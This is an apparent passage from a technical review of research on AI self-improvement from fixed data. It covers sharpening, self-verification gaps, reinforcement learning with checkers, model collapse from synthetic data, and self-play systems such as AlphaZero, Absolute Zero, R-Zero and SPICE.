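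The gain from more computation on the same data is also limited. Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and quantity of data, to estimate epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner absorbs from a dataset. They estimate that as computation grows, the epiplexity of a dataset of *D* tokens approaches a ceiling proportional to *D*^(1−β), where β describes how fast the loss falls with more data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would raise the ceiling about fivefold, while more computation would only bring the learner closer to it. A better learning algorithm might have a different ceiling, and the estimate leaves out any new data that the system computes for itself. The structure that epiplexity measures also may not be useful for a particular task.

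In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the measure to models that write and grade their own exercises. They accept that such a loop can turn computation into learnable structure, provided the exercises are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. But they regard a fixed dataset as a finite source and argue that the system should look for outside material before that source runs out.

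### Training a model towards its own best answers

Computation can also help a language model make better use of what it already knows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. A model often recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one, so it can write many answers, score them itself and train on the highest-scoring ones. If this works, the model then gives such answers at the first attempt.

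The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model generates one token at a time, so it can easily miss the most probable answer. Suppose it begins with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B, one ending has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and miss the most probable answer, which starts with B.

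Huang and colleagues had small models write 50 answers to each problem and then trained them on the answers they rated most probable. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by about 19% relative to its usual answers. In three other tests the gains were about 12%, 9% and 2%. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which a closed system couldn't have identified without an answer key. Choosing from more answers sometimes made the results worse. In some cases the model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and in others they were higher for short answers that left out the reasoning.

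Sharpening can work only if the good answer turns up. An answer with probability *p* appears at least once in *n* independent samples with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An answer that a model gives with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 99% chance in 500. An answer with a probability of zero will not appear in any number of samples.

The model must then pick out the good answer. One method is majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and three wrong ones have 25%, 25% and 20%. With enough samples, the right answer will almost always win, and training on the winner can raise its probability from 30% to nearly 100%. But if a single wrong answer has 45%, it will win instead, and the same training will nearly eliminate the right one.

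Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the top-rated answer. This average is a special case of the concentrability coefficient used to measure a log's coverage. When answers have known features related to their scores, a learner can avoid this limit by deliberately trying answers that reveal how those features relate to the scores. In some cases, this needs exponentially fewer samples. A closed system could explore this way because the process uses only text.

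### The gap between judging and producing

*Mind the Gap*, by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), measures how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. It defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If a model gets 40% of its answers right, and 55% of those it approves are right, the gap is 15 points. If only 40% of the approved answers are right, the gap is zero and the model gains nothing from filtering.

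Song and colleagues collected 128 answers per question from open models released up to 2024 and measured how much accuracy improved when a model filtered its answers using its own verdicts. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing or got worse. With the more reliable ways of asking for a verdict, the gain as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computation used in pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to affect how much a model can later gain from itself, as well as how well it performs at first.

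The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions, four models of very different sizes all had gaps below one point. The largest answered 41% of the questions correctly, but reviewing its answers added at most 0.3 points, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either, as the data processing inequality would suggest. On 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the largest model solved about 9% of the puzzles, and its filtered answers were right about 26% of the time. The three smaller models gained almost nothing, so a weak model may fail even at an easy check.

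Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their approved answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. The model the researchers tested for variety also got worse at finding a right answer when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that it rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

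Later experiments found larger gains but also a plateau. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, began at 31% accuracy. Training on its own verdicts raised this to 41% after one round and 44% after three, while training with the true answers raised it to 53%. A 12-billion-parameter version that criticised and revised its own work reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the true answers. A strong enough model can therefore sometimes replace the answer key, at least for puzzles whose solutions follow entirely from the question.

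### New abilities or more reliable old ones

At degree 3, a mechanical checker grades answers in place of the model, so training no longer reinforces a common wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with such a checker gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded (pass@*k*). The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models solved more when each had many. In one experiment, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen mathematics problems from 10% to 28% with one attempt, but lowered it from 69% to 64% with 256 attempts. Given many attempts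 at 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to six hard competition problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for five. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing the tests by luck is very unlikely. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what a model could solve, but those solutions are new information.

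Yue and colleagues suspect that pretraining both helps and limits the model. A language model has far more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so it finds correct answers only because pretraining guides it towards plausible ones. Training then reinforces the answers that were correct. In their main comparison, the model had eight attempts at each problem. A correct solution with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts, and training can't reinforce it if it doesn't appear.

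In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models and divided the gains into three parts. "Finishing" means answering before the token limit, "reliability" means being right more often once finished, and "reach" means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems where the reverse happened. Under tight token limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the limit gave the starting models enough room to answer, most of the gain was reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up under further sampling or a reading of the solution.

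These results support Yue and colleagues, but the models had at most 32 billion parameters and had already learned from stronger ones, which may have left less to discover. The length of training may also matter. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study of how to diagnose failed training runs, found that training on 1,200 worked examples raised a model's score on hard problems from 0.31 to 0.79. A further 60 steps of reinforcement learning then added no detectable improvement on familiar problems and a third of a point out of 100 on unfamiliar ones. But 60 steps is very little, and the model had already nearly solved the benchmark after training on the worked examples.

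### When known steps combine

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial language in which researchers could check every step. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch on single replacements such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". The model then had to reduce long strings to one target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. The checker tested for the right format and final letter, but not whether the steps in between were valid.

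At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", although the pretraining data contained only single steps. Merged steps overtook single ones only after roughly 12,500 rounds of training, so a short run would have missed them.

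A simpler method, which trained only on successful attempts, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to lead to the right letter. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were more common in failures. The merged steps emerged only if pretraining had organised the single steps into procedures that the model could later shorten. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Some of the shortcuts it learned also worked on a type of problem for which training had never required them.

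The token limit complicates the comparison. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, and Yang would count part of such a gain as finishing within the limit. ProRL, which trained models for unusually long, reported that they solved problems the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. But when Yang tested a later version on physics at that version's own token limit, his basic division of the gain attributed all of it to finishing. The trained model was also somewhat more reliable on problems that both models finished.

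The theory of offline reinforcement learning fits degree 2 fairly well, because a model that overrates an answer has no outside score to correct it. It fits degree 3 less well, because the checker supplies that score. Coverage is still a problem in degree 3, since the model can't learn from a success it never produces.

But a model can learn to produce a solution it would almost never find by chance if it practices on shorter problems first. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If it first trains on problems that need only one or two of these steps, it will succeed in 10% or 1% of its attempts. If this practice raises its success at each step to 90%, it will get the 20-step solution right 12% of the time. A learner with a fixed log gains in the same way when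 it joins good pieces of different runs. Both need the pieces to be available, and this kind of practice can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need models whose pretraining data they knew completely. They could withhold certain combinations of steps from one model's data and an essential step from another's, then train both models with a checker on problems that became harder over many rounds. They would also have to give each original model as much computation as its trained version had used, spent on longer answers and many more attempts, and check the steps in every successful answer. If the trained model still solved problems that the original missed, and solved more of them after each round, computation would be adding abilities. If the advantage disappeared when computation was equal, training would only have reduced the computation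 needed to use existing abilities. Testing the model that lacked the essential step would show whether search can find a step missing from the corpus. Abdulsalam and colleagues have done part of this, but they allowed the original model only 1,024 short attempts at each problem.

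## Training on synthetic data: when it helps and when it degrades a model

Self-grading and reinforcement learning use a model's output to make its better answers more likely. Synthetic data can also replace the corpus, with one model writing text and another learning from it by prediction, as it would from books. Some experiments with this method have damaged models and others have improved them. The damage is called model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy because each one trains on the output of the one before.

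### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The mechanism appears even without a neural network. Suppose we draw 100 points from a population that follows a bell curve and fit a new bell curve to them. We then draw 100 points from the fitted curve, discard the old points, fit another curve to the new ones, and repeat.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the values are. The 100 points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so a fit based on their own mean comes out slightly too narrow on average. For *n* points,

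expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With 100 points, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant. However, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and repeated multiplication shrinks it in a typical run even when the factor averages 1. Similarly, a gambler whose stake grows or shrinks by half at each coin toss has a constant expected stake, but a win and a loss together leave only 75% of it. A few runs in which the variance grows keep the average up while it shrinks in most of the others. With the corrected formula, the variance in a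 typical run falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports simulations of up to 500 rounds with 100 points each, and also concludes that variety disappears with high probability. The mean drifts too, since each round adds a small random error that nothing corrects.

Larger samples slow this degradation. With a million points per round, the expected variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Rare items can disappear sooner. If a model draws words independently at their recorded frequencies, a word that occurs once in the corpus has a 37% chance of being absent from a synthetic corpus of the same size, and the next model will then never produce it. Under bounds derived by Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while one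 that occurred once has a chance of about 3% at most.

### What happened to language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the set, they then had the model generate the next 64, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another.

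The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles had lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models trained without any original articles lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. Over the generations, the models wrote more of what the first model would have found likely, but they also began to write things it would never have produced. In one example, a prompt about medieval church towers produced, by the fifth generation, text about something translated into more than 100 languages.

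The decline was milder than the word "collapse" suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The design also had two features with opposite effects. The models generated text by beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so removes variety by itself. But every generation produced continuations of the original articles, so even the models trained without the original data were not fully cut off from it.

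Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had gone up. Another group read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stayed bounded.

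### Replacing the corpus or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of using synthetic text. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. In each round, they used the latest model to generate a new dataset of the same size, then trained another model from scratch. Prediction error rose each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original stories and all earlier synthetic ones.

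The accumulating models had more data to train on, so the researchers also tried replacing the old data with a growing set of purely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why accumulating data limits the error. If each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If the data accumulates instead, the batch from round *i* is only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total added error stays below about 1.64 times what a single round adds under replacement.

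| Training data in each round | Squared error after 100 rounds (first model = 1) | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic set, always the same size | 100 | Grows in proportion to the rounds |
| Only synthetic data from the newest model, with *i* times as much in round *i* | 5.2 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and every synthetic set so far | 1.63 | Never exceeds 1.64 |

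A system with a fixed corpus can easily keep its original text forever, so it has no reason to train under the conditions in the first two rows. The third row doesn't show improvement either, because the first model, trained on real data alone, is the best one the system will ever have in that setting. Some language models did improve slightly with accumulation, but they also trained for more steps as their datasets grew, which may explain the gain. The "real" stories in these models' training data were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

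Accumulation protected some kinds of model less well than others. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

The share of real data also matters, and how much is needed depends on what one wants to preserve. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all the real data with synthetic data leads to collapse in a bell-curve model, and it gives a further bound under which even 1% real data changes the result. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that, in its model, enough real data in each round prevents a total loss of variety, but the distribution can still drift away from what the first model learned and become steadily less accurate. Keeping that drift small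 requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

### The claimed proof that AI cannot improve itself

The 2026 claim that mathematics proves AI cannot improve itself goes back to Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. Zenil describes training as a repeated mixture:

training data = α × new real data + (1 − α) × the current model's output

One theorem assumes that α is zero and that each model fits a finite sample of its predecessor's output and is flexible enough to overfit that sample. The expected entropy of the output, a measure of its variety, then falls every round, and the models end up producing only a few kinds of output. Zenil concludes that in such a loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". In another theorem, the share α shrinks towards zero. Each round, the model's average moves a fraction α of the way back towards the true average and picks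 up a random error. As α shrinks, this correction vanishes and the average drifts in a random walk.

These results agree with the bell-curve example, and Zenil adds that, by the data processing inequality, such a loop can't gain information about the world. But concluding from this that AI can't improve itself requires several assumptions that don't match how developers train models, or how a sensible closed system would train itself.

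Zenil's formula leaves out reused real text and assumes that all data that isn't new comes from the current model. Suppose instead that a closed system keeps its original corpus and each round adds synthetic text equal in size to that corpus. By round 100 the corpus is only 1% of the training data, and its share keeps falling towards zero, yet the regression error stays below 1.64 times its starting value. This system still has its original text and the output of early, more accurate models, whereas Zenil's has only the latest model's output.

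The random walk also depends on the errors staying the same size. If each round used enough additional synthetic text, the errors would shrink fast enough for their sum to stay bounded, even with no real data. In the regression example, round *i* would need *i*² times as much text as the first round. The drift is therefore not mathematically inevitable, though preventing it this way would take an excessive amount of text.

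More importantly, nothing in the loop selects good output. Zenil makes an exception for systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". That exempts proof checkers and program tests, and therefore most of degree 3, where AI has recently made some of its fastest progress. Zenil argues that any other verifier would fail, because a learned verifier would collapse along with the model and the model would exploit a fixed one. But a learned verifier would collapse this way only if it kept retraining on the loop's output. Exploitation of a fixed verifier is an example of Goodhart's law, which is a serious practical problem but hasn't been proven to hold for every possible test.

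Finally, the theorems measure success by how closely a model matches the distribution of human text. Because people make mistakes, a model that always adds correctly is less varied than the people who wrote the corpus and matches their text less closely, so it counts as degraded by this measure.

The warning is still valid for models that copy unfiltered output from their immediate predecessors. The revised version of Zenil's paper, retitled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, makes a narrower claim. It includes the experiment in which a learner recovered a hidden rule once it had an independent verifier. Zenil also writes that if a system generates its own data and checks it against independent evidence, the checking counts as part of the system's ability to learn.

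### What a filter adds

Developers usually discard the worst of a model's output before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed the effects of this filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their regression model, a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example according to whether it fits the verifier's assumptions. Rejecting bad examples reduces random error, so the model often improves at first. But over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades, and the model converges on the verifier's assumptions.

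Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, a model's estimate typically misses by 3, and the verifier favours answers near 11. Training on those answers will bring the model to 11, which reduces its error from 3 to 1. If its first estimate had typically missed by only 0.5, the same verifier would have made it worse. A stricter verifier only brings the model to 11 sooner.

Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, it produced new digits, a filter kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each numeral, and the generator trained on those. The images degenerated without the filter, but with it they became nearly as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images. On a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator trained with the filter scored 21.17 and the one trained on 60,000 real images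 scored 17.56.

However, the filter had learned from the 60,000 real images, so it passed on information that the generator lacked. Filters trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains or made the generator worse. A closed system that had all 60,000 images would have gotten a better result by training the generator on them directly. A similar test on news summaries has the same limitation, because the filter compared the model's summaries with human-written ones and kept the closest-matching eighth.

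When a model has to filter its own answers, the gains are smaller and stop sooner. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

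In the puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, Qi and colleagues also took a model already trained once on its own verdicts and trained it again. A second round on its own verdicts added less than 3 points, while a second round with the true answers added more than 12. The model could evidently still learn from its own attempts if something other than the model sorted them correctly.

### Getting more out of a fixed source

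Synthetic text can also restate what a source contains in a form that a model learns from more easily. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that a model may need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, and that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. If a corpus includes only one statement that Anna Holm was a village's first mayor, a model may fail to name her when asked who the village's first mayor was. A rewritten sentence that starts with the village can help the model answer, though it adds no information about the world.

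Yang and colleagues tested this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. A language model listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote a passage about how each pair or group of three was connected. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the size of the source. The researchers trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these passages and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the source texts without letting it consult them. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, a gain about 80% as large as the one it got from having the texts available.

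Simple paraphrasing worked much less well, and its benefit faded quickly as the amount of text grew. Accuracy with the connected notes kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling raised accuracy by about the same amount. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) models this growth as a mixture of exponential curves, which eventually level off, as expected when the source contains limited information.

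But the corpus in this experiment was not fixed, because GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, wrote all 455 million tokens. The researchers prompted it to discuss each connection in the context of the source, which discourages invention but doesn't keep out background knowledge. Even if it had added no outside facts, it could infer more from the source than Llama 3 8B could, and those inferences entered the notes. The experiment shows that a short text contains far more than a model learns by training on it directly, but not that Llama 3 8B could have written equally useful notes for itself.

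This matters for synthetic data in general because much of it comes from a stronger "teacher" model. Text from a teacher can be several times as effective as real text, but the student model's performance quickly converges on the teacher's.

### Learning to write from the corpus itself

Zitong Yang, the first author of that paper, later worked on a method without a teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start from the observation that ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, although many of them have a common subject. A research paper and a program that implements it are an example. Their method has three steps:

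1. Search the corpus for pairs of similar documents.
2. Train the model, which has already learned from the corpus, to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the corpus, let it write related ones, and train a model on the original and synthetic documents together.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model in two settings, one with 10 billion tokens of distinct real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens, the other with 50 billion and 1 trillion. The obvious alternative was to repeat the real text 20 times. Earlier research had found that up to four repetitions are nearly as good as new text, and that returns diminish rapidly after about 40. To set an upper limit, they also trained a model with access to up to 20 times as much distinct real text.

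Training on the synthetic documents consistently worked better than repeating the original text, and it produced a significant part of the gain from additional real text. Many of the synthetic documents used an idea from the first document in a different text rather than paraphrasing it. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't extract everything in a corpus, and that a model can recover some of the rest by writing. The result also fits poorly with a simple reading of model collapse, since the model improved by training on unfiltered text from a model much like itself. However, the original documents stayed in the mix, and each synthetic document was based on a real one.

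Starting from real documents probably helps preserve variety. Yu and colleagues asked several models to write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each had produced. Without examples, the most varied model produced about 12 kinds. A model that started from a whole dataset of instructions produced about 29, more than the 20 in the small set of human-written examples used as a reference.

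A model can also write out the reasoning that a text leaves unsaid and train on it. For example, a textbook may go from one equation to the next with the words "it follows that", and the model can fill in the missing steps. The corpus provides a partial check, because good reasoning should make the next line easier to predict. If a model gives the book's next equation a probability of 1% without the added steps and 25% with them, the steps were probably useful. The model must not see that equation before writing the steps, or it could raise the probability by copying the equation into them. The check also fails where the book is wrong, because reasoning that leads to the book's error would also raise the probability.

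### A fair test of a fixed corpus

Synthetic text can give a learner more practice with a fact, combine facts from separate documents, and spell out what follows from them. It can't supply a fact that the documents neither state nor imply. An experiment could use this distinction to detect help from outside the corpus. Researchers would write one set of questions whose answers follow from two or more documents, and another whose answers they had removed from the corpus and that can't be inferred from what remains. A gain on only the first set would suggest that the system had made better use of the corpus, while a gain on both would point to information leaking in from outside.

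Yang, Zhang and colleagues come close to a strict test, because their synthesizer learned from the same corpus as the final model. In a strict test, everything else would also have to come from that corpus, including the network that measures document similarity, any filter, and any examples in the prompts. The comparison would also have to count all the computation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of tokens each model trained on, but writing the synthetic documents also takes computation, which a competing method could use for a larger model or for better-tuned repetition of the corpus.

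One round of this would show only that a model can improve once. To test whether the gains continue, each improved model would have to write the next synthetic corpus from the same original documents, with the same budget each time. If fresh models learned more from each new corpus than from the one before, the system would be getting better at using its source. If the gains faded after two or three rounds, as they did for models that graded their own answers, the method would have extracted most of what it could in the first round.

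## Self-play and self-set problems: where the feedback comes from

A model that rewrites its corpus gets more practice with what the corpus contains, but no feedback on its mistakes. Self-play provides feedback on every attempt. A model competes against copies of itself or sets problems for them, and training reinforces whatever succeeds. AlphaZero became superhuman this way, given only the rules of its games, and since 2025 several research groups have tried the same with language models. How well self-play works, and for how long, depends largely on what determines whether an attempt succeeded.

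### How AlphaZero learned from rules alone

AlphaZero started with a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gave a probability for each legal move and a value that predicted the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program used the rules to search many possible continuations. It spent most of this search on moves to which the network gave high probabilities and that still looked good a few moves later, and it tended to play the move it had searched most.

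At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. For every position in the game, training then adjusted the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the result and *v* is the value the network predicted. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability and π(*a*) is the share of the search that went to that move. (The complete formula also penalises large weights.) Suppose the network gave a queen sacrifice a probability of 5%, but 60% of the search went to it. Training moves the 5% towards 60%, so later searches will reach similar sacrifices sooner. If the network valued the position at 0.5 and then lost (*z* = −1), the squared error is 2.25, and training lowers its value for such positions.

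The search improves on the network's first guess because it looks further ahead, and a better network then makes the next search better. The final results of the games ground this process in actual wins and losses. The opponent has the same weights, so it is always about equally strong, and the games stay instructive as the program improves. Schaul describes such self-play as an unlimited stream of experience in which the winner of every game is known.

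A passive agent learns only from its log, so it cannot try an action it overrates and correct the estimate. When AlphaZero overrates a move, it plays the move, its opponent exploits the mistake, and the loss lowers the estimate. AlphaZero needs no log because the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, determine what happens after any legal move in any position.

### Setting problems for oneself

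Researchers adapt this to language models by replacing the game with problems. A proposer writes a problem, a solver attempts it several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training updates both the proposer and the solver. These two may be the same model with different instructions.

The solver gets a reward for right answers. The proposer needs a different reward, because a solver learns little from problems that are far too easy or far too hard. In a common form of this training, the solver learns from an attempt only to the extent that the attempt's score differs from the average for the same problem. If the solver tries a problem eight times and always succeeds or always fails, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for problems that the solver sometimes gets right.

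*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this loop with the programming language Python as the verifier. Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and gives it the input 3, 1, 3. Python runs it and returns 1, 3. The solver may then have to predict that output, or find any input that produces it. In a third kind of problem, the solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also works on the other half.

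The system accepts a problem only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but note that the model could have started without it.

The trained models were tested on standard coding and mathematics problems not used in the self-play. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although the self-play involved only code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On problems similar to those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

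Self-play raised the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's score from 39.8 to about 46.8, while the version its developer had refined with ordinary training scored 46.7. Self-play therefore replaced much human-written training material, which is useful for a closed system, but in this case it scored barely higher than training with such material.

"Zero data" refers only to the problems, since pretraining had already given these models a vast amount of human text and code. That pretraining affected how much they could gain. The code-specialised model began behind the general one in mathematics and finished slightly ahead. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which started with much weaker scores, gained only 3.2 points on average.

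Running Python code can check whether an answer is right, but not whether the problem is worth solving. A proposer could keep generating moderately difficult list-sorting puzzles indefinitely, and every one would pass the verifier.

### When no program can check the answer

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the solver answer each question many times and uses its most common answer as the answer key. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the attempts agree with that answer.

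This worked at first. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds, according to Huang, Yu and colleagues. But Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *SPICE* that R-Zero's performance falls after three or four rounds, as the accuracy of the voted answers used to assign rewards drops from 79% to 63%.

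The design causes the decline. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder questions to keep the vote near an even split, and the most common answer to a harder question is more often wrong. AlphaZero's opponents also became stronger, but the result of a chess game is just as certain when the game is harder.

SPICE, built by Liu, Jin and colleagues, takes its answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question together with an answer from the text, and the solver gets only the question. The passage gives the proposer information that the solver lacks, whereas the proposer in R-Zero has no such advantage.

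The same passage can support harder questions as training goes on. For example, one passage gave the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about the distance to a star that an imaginary alien moon exactly covers during an eclipse. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away. Answering this takes some reasoning, but the answer still matches a figure in the passage.

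SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9. To check that both the proposer and the solver were improving, SPICE paired new versions of each with an older version of the other. The older solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer learned to write harder questions. Newer solvers raised the success rate on the older proposer's questions from 55% to 85%.

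Liu, Jin and colleagues call documents a "near-inexhaustible" source of feedback and present their system, SPICE, as an alternative to closed self-play. But their experiment used a fixed corpus of 20,000 documents. Training drew 128 of them in each of 640 steps, so it used each document about four times on average. SPICE is therefore evidence that a fixed corpus can provide feedback as well as text, though the experiment doesn't show what would happen after many more passes, such as forty.

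The system started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with the corpus and 40.7 without it, so about 60% of the gain needed no documents. The subject of the documents also mattered. Training on mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics score, 53.4, and the worst general score, 29.8. Training on general documents alone gave 44.4 in mathematics and 37.0 in general.

The verifier can still be wrong when questions are drawn from documents. As proposer, the model writes the question and picks out the answer from a passage, and the verifier only compares the solver's answer with that one. If the proposer misreads the passage or writes an ambiguous question, training rewards the solver for matching an unreliable answer.

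### Feedback from the model's own reaction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dropped the answer key altogether so that a model could practise on tasks such as advice and creative writing. The proposer writes a request and a short hint. The model answers the request without the hint, and the system measures how much less likely that answer would have been if the model had seen the hint:

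δ = average over tokens of [log *p*(token | request) − log *p*(token | request, hint)]

δ is zero if the hint changes nothing and about 0.69 if it halves the probability of every token in the original answer. The proposer's reward increases with δ, on the theory that a hint changes the answer most when the request is hard and the hint supplies something the model lacked. The model then answers again with the hint and is trained to prefer the second answer to the first.

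δ does not measure whether the hint is right, and a convincing false hint could change the answer as much as a true one. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the system, but its strength depends on how often the hint actually improves the answer. They also discard the half of the pairs with the largest δ before the final training step, partly because strong hints may give the answer away.

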